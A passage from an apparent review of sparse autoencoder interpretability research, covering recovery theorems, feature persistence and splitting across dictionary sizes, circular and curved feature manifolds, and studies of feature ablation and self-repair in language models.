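Here $f(x)$ is the model's representation of the input $x$, $a_i$ is the direction of atom $i$, and $z_i(x)$ is the nonnegative amount of atom $i$ in the input. There are $M$ atoms, and at most $K$ are present in any input. The sum equals $f(x)$ exactly. The directions must also be distinct enough that one can work out the amounts from $f(x)$ alone.

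Peng and colleagues use this to prove that the atoms are unique in a strong sense, as long as every combination of $K$ atoms occurs in sufficiently varied amounts. No other dictionary that meets the same conditions can describe every input exactly with a lower limit on active features, and one with fewer features in total must use at least $2K$ of them on some input.

The coloured shapes don't contradict this, even though the nine combined features halve the number of active ones, because the example breaks the theorem's condition. No input is both blue and green, and every colour and shape occurs in the same amount. If an input could contain 1 unit of blue and 0.5 of square, the "blue square" direction alone could not reconstruct it, and the basic features would have an advantage. Purely binary concepts fall outside the theorem for the same reason. This creates a tension within the switch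 picture, because the more nearly concepts are simply present or absent, the less assurance the theorem gives that their features won't be combined with others.

Real SAEs have fewer features than there are atoms and reconstruct activations only approximately. For these, Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that contain atom $i$, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the $m$ most common. An SAE with $m$ features, the correct $K$ and a loss close enough to the minimum recovers every atom for which

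$$p_i \geq C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, so the SAE recovers more and more atoms, starting with the most common.

Their informal reason is that separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more useful than a combined one. Someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day might invent the word "sidewalktree", but would then need two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", to describe a tree on its own.

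The guarantee is weak in practice. If the frequency of the $n$th most common atom is proportional to $1/n^2$, the guaranteed number of atoms grows only with $\sqrt{m}$, so quadrupling the dictionary size only about doubles that number. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees. The theorem also assumes that any two atoms sometimes occur apart, which isn't true of a parent and child.

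A further theorem covers families of one parent and two children, but it guarantees only that features recover when each is present, not their directions. For any $\lambda \geq 0$,

$$z_p\,a_p + z_c\,a_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p)$$

where $p$ is the parent and $c$ the child. Both sides give the same vector, with the same features on. But on the right, clamping the child feature on also subtracts some of the parent. A feature could therefore detect its concept perfectly and still have the wrong effect when someone turns it up.

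### Testing the theory

The theory makes three predictions:

- Many features in a small SAE should have a match in every larger one.
- SAEs trained on different data should share the features that are common in both datasets.
- Large enough SAEs should contain both parent and child features, even if the parent is missing at intermediate sizes.

Peng and colleagues tested these on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, mainly for search. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on about 90 million texts. They matched features one to one between SAEs, requiring a cosine of at least 0.7 between decoder directions. The table compares these matches with a control that changed only the seed.

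| Dictionary size | Gemini: matched at the same size with a new seed | Gemini: matched at every larger size | Nemotron: matched at every larger size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

About 70% of the features at size 4,096 had a match in all five larger SAEs, which is hard to explain if features simply become narrower as the dictionary grows. The share was lower at 32,768, even though those features needed matches in only two larger SAEs. Most of the missing matches are probably due to the difference in random seeds, since even another SAE of the same size matched only 54.5% of the features. As the theory predicts, the number of matched features still rose with size, from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881 for Gemini, and common features were much more likely to persist than rare ones at sizes of 16,384 and above.

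To test the second prediction, they trained SAEs with 16,384 features on five mixtures of the data. Any two of these SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their features. With principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, the shared portion was at most 15% and usually about 1%. Some pairs of mixtures had texts in common, which may have raised the higher figures, but other pairs had none, such as the one that separated Wikipedia-based datasets from the rest.

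To test the third, they looked for features that matched known categories: the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, they chose the best feature and an activation threshold on one part of the data and measured the F1 score on another. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average F1 was highest in one of the two largest SAEs.

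As the dictionary grew, a parent feature for words that start with "a" mostly stopped activating on words that start with "ab", then recovered. At dictionary size 512, the best feature for "a" was active on 96% of "ab" words. At 2,048, this fell to 24% because a separate "ab" feature had taken over part of the "a" direction. At 131,072, it was back to 95%, even though the "ab" feature still existed.

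Peng and colleagues explain this with three related concepts, pet, dog and cat. An SAE with room for one feature learns "pet" with a little "dog" and "cat" mixed in, and this feature is active on all three concepts. An SAE with room for two learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no single feature covers all pets. An SAE with room for three can learn each concept separately.

However, dictionary size may not be the cause. In the main experiments, $k$ also rose, from 32 in the smallest SAEs to 128 in the largest. When Peng and colleagues set $k$ to 128 throughout, the dip for "a" disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active features, which agrees with the earlier evidence that too low an L0 makes features mix concepts. The parent's return therefore isn't clear evidence that size alone has an effect.

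A weak sparsity penalty can also cause splitting. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports a test on small networks whose task limits the number of meaningful features. As the dictionary grew, the number of features levelled off with a suitable L1 penalty but kept rising with a penalty ten times weaker.

### Are the results comparable?

The figures for different seeds come from different matching rules, but also from very different SAEs:

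| Study | Activations | Dictionary size | Rule for a match (cosine threshold 0.7) | Features that recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 | Several | Most similar decoder direction | 94% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Most similar decoder direction | 75% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 32,768 | One-to-one, decoder | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | One-to-one, encoder and decoder | 42% |
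| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | One-to-one, encoder and decoder | 30% |

Requiring one-to-one pairs makes little difference. Gerasimov and colleagues found nearly the same set of matches with and without it, and Paulo and Belrose found nearly the same share. Requiring the encoder to match as well is stricter, but encoder and decoder similarities were strongly correlated in Pythia. The design and size of the SAE probably matter more. Leask and colleagues used ReLU SAEs, which are the most stable design. Overlap also falls as dictionaries grow, and at 32,768 features, the results of Peng and colleagues and of Paulo and Belrose are only about 12 percentage points apart.

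Comparisons between SAEs of different sizes are harder to reconcile because Leask and colleagues measure how many of the larger SAE's features are new, while Peng and colleagues measure how many of the smaller SAE's features survive in the larger one. Both numbers can be high at once, and the recovery principle predicts that a larger SAE will contain new features.

The two sides also interpret the same cosine threshold of 0.7 differently. Peng and colleagues take it to indicate the same feature, while Leask and colleagues take it to indicate one that may have split off from an earlier feature or combined several. In the coloured shapes example, "blue square" has a cosine of 0.707 with both "blue" and "square", so it counts as a match for either. Pairing each of the six basic features with a different combined one would therefore give a persistence rate of 100%, even though none of the basic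 features had persisted.

Comparing when features are active would reveal this error, because the correlation between "blue" and "blue square" is only 0.5 if all nine combinations are equally common. Peng and colleagues made this comparison and required a correlation of at least 0.7 for a match. At size 4,096, 60% of Gemini features and 66% of Nemotron features still had a match in every larger SAE. False matches of this kind therefore can't explain most of the result.

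The remaining disagreement is whether large dictionaries combine concepts or separate them. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs had an L0 of about 35 to 44 at every size, while Peng and colleagues allowed up to 128 active features. Peng and colleagues predict that SAEs with too few active features will combine concepts. This could be tested directly by training large SAEs on a language model's residual stream at several values of L0 and applying both papers' methods. Peng and colleagues leave residual streams to future work, and an embedding of a whole text may be organised differently from the activations at a single token.

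*Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) compares SAEs of different sizes on transformers trained on molecules. In the first layer, over 80% of the smaller SAE's features matched a feature in the larger one with a cosine similarity above 0.9, a much stricter threshold than 0.7. In other layers, 55 to 65% did. This is some evidence that persistence isn't limited to embedding models, though the comparison covers a narrower range of sizes.

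### Duplicates and dominant features

Even within one SAE, several features can represent the same concept. Zhang and Wang set five criteria for what they call atomic interpretable units: each feature should represent one concept, each concept should have one feature, the features should together cover all the concepts, no feature should go unused, and few enough should be active on each input for a person to follow. They tested more than 600 SAEs and found that the most heavily used features tend to do worse on the first two criteria.

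Zhang and Wang measured a feature's dominance as its average share of the total activation on a token. The ten most frequently active features typically supply about 8% of the activation in dictionaries with thousands of features, but ordinary averages give every feature equal weight. They therefore divided each SAE's features into four groups by dominance and scored the groups separately. For each feature, a language model read the label and ranked three passages by how strongly they should activate the feature. The passages came from the low end, middle and top of the feature's activation range. Unlike the detection tests described earlier, this checks whether a label predicts the strength of an activation.

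Labels gave a perfect ranking 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% of the time for the rest. Guessing would give one about 17% of the time. The dominant quarter did worse in 65% of the SAEs. The overall difference is small, and it wasn't significant for Gated or JumpReLU SAEs, but it was 5 to 6 percentage points for TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. It remained when Zhang and Wang compared features that were active equally often.

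Features in the dominant quarter also had about 1.6 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature. Two features counted as near-duplicates if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Some pairs of features have similar decoder directions but respond to different inputs. In an SAE trained on Pythia 160M, one feature is active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In the test text, the first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only 7 in common. Yet their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.74, and adding either direction raised the logit of the same chosen word by about 0.6. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. About a fifth of the pairs with similar decoder directions were active in largely separate places.

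Sharding is a problem when a feature is used as a switch to control an effect. After the feature for "the" is ablated, the possessive feature can still produce much the same effect elsewhere, and neither feature's label indicates that the other exists. Sharding also complicates comparisons between SAEs, because a rule that checks only decoder directions could match the feature for "the" in one SAE with the possessive feature in another.

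## Can on/off features represent concepts that form a continuum?

Two features can have similar decoder directions because they represent neighbouring values on one scale, such as consecutive years. When a concept's values lie along a curve or surface in a model's activation space, researchers call that shape a manifold. Each point on it represents one value, and nearby points represent similar values. Moving along the manifold changes the concept's value, whereas changing a single feature's activation changes how much of the concept is present.

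### The circle of weekdays

Engels, Michaud and colleagues reported the best-known example in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). They grouped SAE features with similar decoder directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. For one group in GPT-2, the seven days of the week appeared in order around a circle. Two other groups gave similar plots for the months and for the years of the 20th century.

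They call such a shape a multi-dimensional feature, using "feature" for what the model represents. It counts as a single feature only if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude fail the first condition because they are independent, and dog breeds fail the second if each breed has its own direction.

One direction can't fully describe a position on a circle. If the days of the week are evenly spaced around the circle, neighboring days are about 51° apart, so a direction that points at Monday gives a reading of 1 for Monday and 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. Telling Tuesday from Sunday requires a second coordinate.

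To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as what day is two days from Monday. The models answered 31 and 29 of the 49 weekday questions correctly. The intervention had three steps:

1. Train a probe that maps the activation at the day's token to a point on a circle.
2. Replace that point with the point for another day.
3. Set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions, so that the model can't read the original day from somewhere else.

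In early layers, this moved the answer towards the one for the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about that day. When Engels and colleagues tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended on the angle. They didn't try the same edit along a single direction, so the experiment shows that editing within the plane of the circle is enough to change the answer, but not that editing along one direction would fail.

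The plane found by grouping SAE features worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the activations. At layer 8 of Mistral, the SAE plane changed the difference between the two answers' logits to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the fitted plane. The SAE therefore represented roughly the right plane, but with a group of features rather than a single one.

But the model may not do its arithmetic on this circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from a month question into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the month question's sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never gave a month. The sums lay on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, so this computation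 wasn't one-dimensional either.

### Seven points or a ring?

When a model's representations of weekdays form a circle, that circle could be continuous or just seven separate points. Engels and colleagues found no activations between adjacent days in ordinary text, but the phrase "very late on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously.

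Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found evidence that Llama 3.1 8B represents the days of the week as seven separate points on a circle rather than as a continuum. When they moved the activation around the circle at a constant speed in an early layer, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between. Clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3°, while adjacent days are 44° to 60° apart, and phrases like "very rainy" shifted it about as much as clock times did. Moving the activation up to halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large change in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

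Prompts that left the day uncertain didn't produce activations in the gaps between days either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", activations moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed close to one day's angle. When both days were equally likely, activations were 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when one day was certain. This fits the idea that magnitude represents the model's confidence.

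An SAE with one feature per weekday would leave out little, so the standard example of a continuum is a fairly good case for discrete features. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are already a discrete concept, and that colour might behave differently. Months may also be less clear-cut, because in Mistral the word "winter" falls between December and January.

### Covering a circle with features

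Wind direction is a concept with no natural divisions. Suppose a model represents it as a point on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has $N$ features whose decoder directions are evenly spaced around the circle, starting from north. The angle between neighbours is $\delta = 360°/N$. A wind at angle $\varphi$ past one feature's direction is exactly the sum of that direction and the next, with activations

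$$a = \frac{\sin(\delta - \varphi)}{\sin\delta}, \qquad b = \frac{\sin\varphi}{\sin\delta}$$

With eight features, a north wind gives the north feature an activation of 1 and leaves the others off. For a wind from 22.5°, the north and northeast features both have an activation of 0.54. At 45°, the north feature is off and the northeast feature is at 1.

| Number of features | Arc on which each is on | Average L1 penalty (before multiplying by $\lambda$) |
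|---|---|---|
| 4 | 180° | 1.27 |
| 8 | 90° | 1.05 |
| 24 | 30° | 1.01 |

Reconstruction is perfect in every row, and two features are on at almost every angle. The penalty still falls towards a minimum of 1 as the dictionary grows, so training slightly favours using more features with narrower arcs. (A ReLU encoder can produce these activations exactly with four features but only approximately with more.) In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features on a circle and saw this pattern.

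In the eight-feature SAE, winds at 10° and 30° turn on the same two features and differ only in the ratio of the two activations. Someone who examined the north feature would probably still take it for a discrete unit, because it is off for three quarters of wind directions, its strongest examples are all north winds, and the label "north wind" would score well.

Treating these features as switches also gives odd results. Ablating the north feature at 22.5° leaves a northeast wind at about half strength. Clamping the east feature to 1 during a north wind gives a northeast wind at 1.41 times the normal strength, which isn't on the circle.

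The positions of the arcs are arbitrary too, since rotating all eight decoder directions by 10° would give an equally good dictionary. When Engels and colleagues trained a ten-feature SAE on a circle, the features spread out around it with no natural choice of direction. With only two features, their SAE kept both on for every point and used its bias to shift the circle, so whether a feature was on provided no information about the angle.

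### The shapes that different SAEs assume

Each feature gets an arc because of how the encoder works. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes each type of SAE by the region of activation space where a feature is on. For ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, that region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a feature can match a concept only if a flat boundary separates the concept from all others.

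A straight line cuts a circle into two arcs, so a feature can cover one of them. If a model stored temperature along a straight line, a single ReLU feature could separate high temperatures from low ones, but it couldn't be on only for mild weather. It could if the temperatures lay along a curve that bent enough, so curvature makes it possible for a feature to look like a detector for one value.

A TopK SAE keeps only the k most active features on each token, so the boundaries depend on the angles between the features' directions. This allows more flexible regions, but assumes that concepts differ in direction and not just in length. Using the same number of features on every token also assumes that every concept has the same number of dimensions.

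Hindupur and colleagues tested these assumptions on artificial clusters, each standing for a concept. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features reached an F1 of 1 for clusters that a flat boundary could separate from the others, but never exceeded 0.5 for the rest. In a second test, with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs adjusted the number of active features to the cluster.

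Hindupur and colleagues also designed an SAE called SpaDE, whose features turn on according to distance from learned points. It reached an F1 of 1 on both kinds of cluster, though it sometimes divided one cluster into several. These concepts were all mutually exclusive, unlike most concepts in a language model.

### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of a continuum in a large model. This Anthropic study examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model must predict when the next word won't fit on the line, although it receives only tokens and no layout. The study used a crosscoder with 10 million features. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once.

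Ten features responded to the number of characters since the last line break, in the same pattern as the wind example but with a count in place of an angle. For example, one was on from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Each feature's activation rose smoothly to a peak and then fell, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. At most counts, two features were on at once.

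The researchers then averaged the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. Rebuilding the activations from the ten features gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

A linear probe could also predict the count very well ($R^2 = 0.985$), but this doesn't mean that the model stores it along a single direction. To keep 150 counts far enough apart that way, the model would need very long vectors for the high counts. A curve keeps them apart with vectors of similar length, and it lets later parts of the model rotate the count to compare it with the line width, which isn't possible in one dimension.

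Removing a subspace fitted to this curve had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. In another test, Gurnee and colleagues took a line with 42 characters and replaced the six-dimensional part of its activation with the average for other character counts. This changed whether the model broke the line. Both experiments edited the subspace as a whole, so they don't measure what any of the ten features does alone.

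The same features appeared in dictionaries of different sizes, although some split according to line width. This is more stable than the toy circle would suggest, perhaps because a count has a beginning and an end, so the features can't all shift along it without worsening the fit. Gurnee and colleagues treat the features and the curve as two valid descriptions of one mechanism. They found the curve through the features, but describing the computation feature by feature broke it into many small interactions, which they call a "complexity tax".

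### Capture and tiling

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In global capture, the same small group of features reconstructs every point on the manifold, with no more features than the number of dimensions the manifold needs. In local tiling, different features cover different regions, as with wind directions.

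They prove that capture follows if, among other conditions, every pair of decoder directions has a cosine below $1/(2k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of dimensions that contain the manifold. For a circle, the limit is 1/3. Real SAEs often contain pairs with cosines above 0.7, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

In artificial data with 48 known shapes, the SAE captured the shapes best when an intermediate number of features were active. With fewer, it scattered each shape across unrelated groups. With more, several redundant features covered each point, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution.

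They also found dilution in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained five types of SAE at layer 19 and tested them on concepts such as colour, age, temperature and year. Averaged over concepts and SAE types, reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions. Individual features covered regions that overlapped and were sometimes disconnected. Many of the year features responded to the last digit, so they came on once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

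These results may explain why features change between SAEs. Bhalla and colleagues found that decoder directions matched only weakly across SAE types, but the features' responses along a given manifold matched strongly, so the SAEs had divided the same shape in different ways. SpaDE, the distance-based design, hasn't solved the problem. It explained only about 62% of the variance in Llama's activations, below the 85% minimum that Bhalla and colleagues set for their main analysis.

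### Do manifolds use up larger dictionaries?

If narrower arcs always lower the loss, a larger SAE might spend its extra features on common manifolds and never reach rare concepts. Michaud and colleagues study this by treating training as a choice of how many features, $n_i$, to give each concept $i$. With $p_i$ as the concept's frequency and $L_i(n_i)$ as the loss when it is present, the total loss is

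$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

If every concept is discrete, one feature is enough for each, and an SAE with $N$ features finds the $N$ most common concepts. For manifolds, they assume that the loss falls gradually, as $n_i^{-\beta}$, and that the frequency of the $i$th most common concept is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. When $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to $N$. When $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

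$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large finds about five times as many concepts. Even a single manifold can greatly reduce the number of concepts found. In one simulation, where the most common concept was a manifold with a small $\beta$ and all the others were discrete, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts.

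Whether real SAEs behave like this depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, whose values are unknown. Michaud and colleagues plotted how often features fire in two Gemma Scope SAEs, from most to least frequent, and measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, from which they infer an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative, which is the harmless case. Both estimates are uncertain because tiling and absorption also change how often features fire.

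The estimates of $\beta$ come from SAEs trained on artificial manifolds. On hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre, the loss of some SAEs kept falling past 10,000 features, and $\beta$ was about 0.05 for spheres of 6 to 8 dimensions. When the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two features per dimension, one for each end of each axis.

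The flat boundaries of ReLU features may explain the difference. A feature that covers less than half a circle needs a negative bias, and a bias that gives the right arc at one distance from the centre gives the wrong arc at another. Four features with no bias work at every distance. Weekday activations vary in distance from the centre, and ten features for a count represented in six dimensions is fewer than two per dimension. Both suggest that manifolds won't use up most of the features in larger dictionaries.

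Gemma Scope also shows little sign of many features tiling one small manifold. Such features would have decoder directions almost identical to their neighbours', and few features had a neighbour that close. In one SAE, Michaud and colleagues examined the pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.97 and found that one member of each pair never fired. An SAE trained on an image model had many more close neighbours, though some may just be duplicates.

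### How common are manifolds?

Defenders of one-dimensional features can argue that circles and curves are rare exceptions, and the search by Engels and colleagues gives this some support. They inspected about 500 groups of features in GPT-2 and about 2,000 in Mistral. The only clear cases were weekdays, months and years in GPT-2, and weekdays and months in Mistral. They couldn't tell whether other manifolds were absent, had too many dimensions to recognise in a plot, or were missed by their grouping method.

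The last possibility is a concern because Engels and colleagues grouped features by decoder direction. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping features from three known manifolds, and decoder similarity failed to separate the manifolds. Features that cover distant parts of the same manifold can point in very different directions. Grouping features by whether they fire together or avoid firing together worked much better, and also revealed a manifold for the degree of imprecision in scientific measurements. The few cases that Engels and colleagues found are therefore best read as a minimum.

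Bhalla and colleagues chose most of their manifolds in advance, so their results don't show how common manifolds are either. No one has measured what share of a model's concepts, or of an SAE's features, belongs to a manifold. Even concepts that need only one dimension may not be on/off. Bhalla and colleagues list temperature, age, formality and sentence length as lines. A single feature could in principle represent any one of these, but the value would depend on how strongly the feature is active, not just whether it is on.

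## What happens when a feature is turned off?

If a feature is a switch, ablating it should remove its concept from the model's behaviour. In most experiments, ablating a single feature has only a small effect on the output, and the effect varies with context. Ablating a well-chosen set of features can have a large effect.

### Features for a single word

The easiest features to test are those for a single word, such as "Manhattan", because it is clear which token's logit should change. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched 3.9 million features from six language models for such features. For the ablations, they picked features whose decoder direction matched one token's embedding (the vector that represents the token at the model's input) much better than any other's, which gave between 1 and 328 features per layer. They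 ablated each feature wherever it was active and measured the change in its token's logit. For comparison, they ablated random features with similar activations.

In 178 of the 208 layers tested, across seven combinations of model and SAE, ablating single-token features lowered the token's logit significantly more than ablating random features did. So these features usually push the output in the direction their labels suggest.

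However, the effects were mostly tiny. The median drop was between 0.002 and 0.03 in six of the seven combinations, but 0.37 in the seventh, Llama 3.1 8B. A drop of 0.005 lowers a token's odds by about half a per cent. Effects were larger in layers near the output. In Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope, the average drop rose from 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers to 0.26 in the last quarter. Ablations in early layers disrupted the layers after them more.

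The measurement also misses part of what a feature does. When a feature is active on the word "Manhattan", the logits at that position are predictions for the next word, which is rarely "Manhattan" again. A feature could help the model predict "Project" after "Manhattan" but hardly affect the logit that Cho and colleagues measured.

They also found large differences between families of SAEs. To check whether a token was still readable after the ablation, they applied the model's output matrix directly to the edited vector, which ranks all tokens by how strongly the vector points to them. They counted a feature as "recovered" if its token's average rank number at most roughly doubled. By this measure, 96 to 98% of features recovered in LlamaScope, a collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 62 to 71% in Gemma Scope on the two Gemma 2 models.

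Cho and colleagues interpret a high recovery rate as redundancy, meaning that other features still supply the token. "Recovery" is misleading because they measure the token's rank at the same layer as the ablation, before any later layer could restore it, so a "recovered" token was never removed from the vector. A high rate also doesn't mean that the ablation had little effect, since Llama 3.1 8B had both the highest recovery rate and the largest median drop in the logit.

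The LlamaScope and Gemma Scope tests used different language models, which may explain some of the gap, so comparisons within one model are more informative. Cho and colleagues found 627 cases where a Gemma Scope SAE and a BatchTopK SAE for the same model both had a feature for the same token. Ablating the BatchTopK feature lowered the token's rank by 278 places on average, compared with 196 for the Gemma Scope feature, while recovery rates were about equal. For the token "al", as in "et al.", the logit fell by 2.72 with one SAE and by 0.38 with the other.

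The activation function doesn't seem to explain this. In a comparison of TopK and JumpReLU SAEs of the same size at one layer, the JumpReLU features had the larger effect. For TopK, raising $k$, the number of features active per token, from 25 to 100 cut the average drop from 0.152 to 0.036. Each feature presumably contributes less when more features represent a token.

### Why an ablation may change little

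The simplest reason that turning off a feature has no effect is that it was already off, as with the "starts with S" feature on "short". *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compares SAE features with known concept directions. In a deliberately poor SAE, ablating 17 of the 22 matched features had no effect because they were inactive when their concepts were present. This also happened with 2 of 22 features in a good SAE. One of the 17 inactive features in the poor SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the correct direction.

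Other active features may also represent the same concept. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a chatbot's personas, argues that ablation therefore understates a feature's role, and tests features by amplifying them instead. But a feature with a similar decoder direction can't compensate if it is off on the token where the other is ablated. Zhang and Wang report a cosine of 0.94 between the effects of sharded features, which have similar decoder directions but are active in largely separate places.

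A third possibility is that later layers compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one of a language model's attention layers, which move information between token positions, another layer partly made up for it. This was surprising because the models had been trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages backups.

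In a well-studied example, GPT-2 small reads a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" and predicts "Mary". Certain heads raise the logit of that name directly. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that after the main heads with this role were ablated, backup heads increased their contribution from 0.57 to 1.68, and the correct name's lead over the other name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Judging the main heads by this small drop would therefore understate their importance.

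Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure compensation as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

where the direct effect is what a head adds to the correct token's logit without going through later components. If a head adds 0.5 directly, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token.

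They attribute perhaps 30% of it to normalisation. Before computing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a component usually shortens the vector, so the model divides what remains by a smaller number, which makes it larger than before.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation doesn't require any component to switch on. In their account, some later components oppose a signal all the time, in proportion to its strength. They describe a later component's contribution to the correct answer as

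$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the earlier signal (1 in the normal model, 0 when it no longer favours either answer), "own" is the part that doesn't depend on that signal, and $\gamma$ is negative for a component that opposes it.

For example, suppose an earlier component adds 2 to a logit, and a later neuron subtracts half of whatever that component adds. Together they add 1. Removing the component also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by 1 instead of 2. The formula above gives a self-repair of 1, even though the neuron subtracts half of the component's contribution in both cases.

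Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false questions in four language models. Of the 81 later components they examined, 68 responded reliably to the strength of the earlier signal, and 52 of these opposed it. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This is far less than Rushing and Nanda estimated, but the two studies used different tasks and ablated different components.

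These four studies ablated heads, layers and neurons, not SAE features, so they don't measure how much the model compensates when a feature is turned off. It probably does compensate, because a later neuron that opposes a direction in the residual stream should oppose it whatever its source.

### The same edit in different contexts

Ablating a feature always removes a multiple of the same decoder direction, but the effect on the output can vary because later layers combine that direction with the rest of the context.

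Suppose a feature signals with strength $s = 1$ that the model should copy an earlier word. One later neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(s + a - 1)$ and adds the result to the logit for "apple", where $a$ is 1 if "apple" is the word to copy and 0 otherwise. Another neuron does the same for "car". Ablating the feature lowers the "apple" logit by 1 when the word to copy is "apple", and the "car" logit by 1 when it is "car". The changes to the two logits are $(-1, 0)$ in the first case and $(0, -1)$ in the second, which are at right angles even though the ablation removed the same vector both times.

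Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how often real features have a consistent effect. They used three SAEs (ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka), each with about 65 thousand features, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they took up to 64 contexts where it was active and computed

$$\Delta_i^{(c)} = \phi_c(\hat{x} - f_i(x)\,d_i) - \phi_c(\hat{x})$$

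where $\phi_c$ stands for everything the later layers do to turn an activation vector into logits in context $c$. Both terms leave out the reconstruction error. The result is a list of changes, one for each token in the vocabulary. Repeating this in many contexts gives a cloud of such vectors for each feature.

They then scaled every vector in the cloud to length one and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs. If the average was at least 0.8, the feature could count as a "directed ray", meaning that ablating it pushes the logits in one consistent direction. Otherwise, they checked for simpler patterns, such as effects that all lie within a few dimensions.

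Hoang and colleagues took one group of features from four tasks whose answers depend on operations within the prompt. The model had to copy an arbitrary word, look up a label that the prompt assigned to certain words, apply a rule about made-up categories, or translate a word after seeing examples. They chose features that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples, across nearly all versions of the prompt. This gave 239 features over the 12 combinations of task and SAE, with features that serve several tasks counted more than once.

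The other group was tied to facts about cities. An automated search looked for features that could change the model's answer about a city's country without changing its answers about the city's other properties, such as language. For example, copying their activations from a prompt about Tokyo to one about Paris should make the model answer "Japan".

| Features | Number tested | One consistent direction | A few dimensions | Diffuse | Unclassified |
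|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 | 74 | 159 |
| Facts, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 1,860 | 4,760 |
| Facts, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 277 | 441 |
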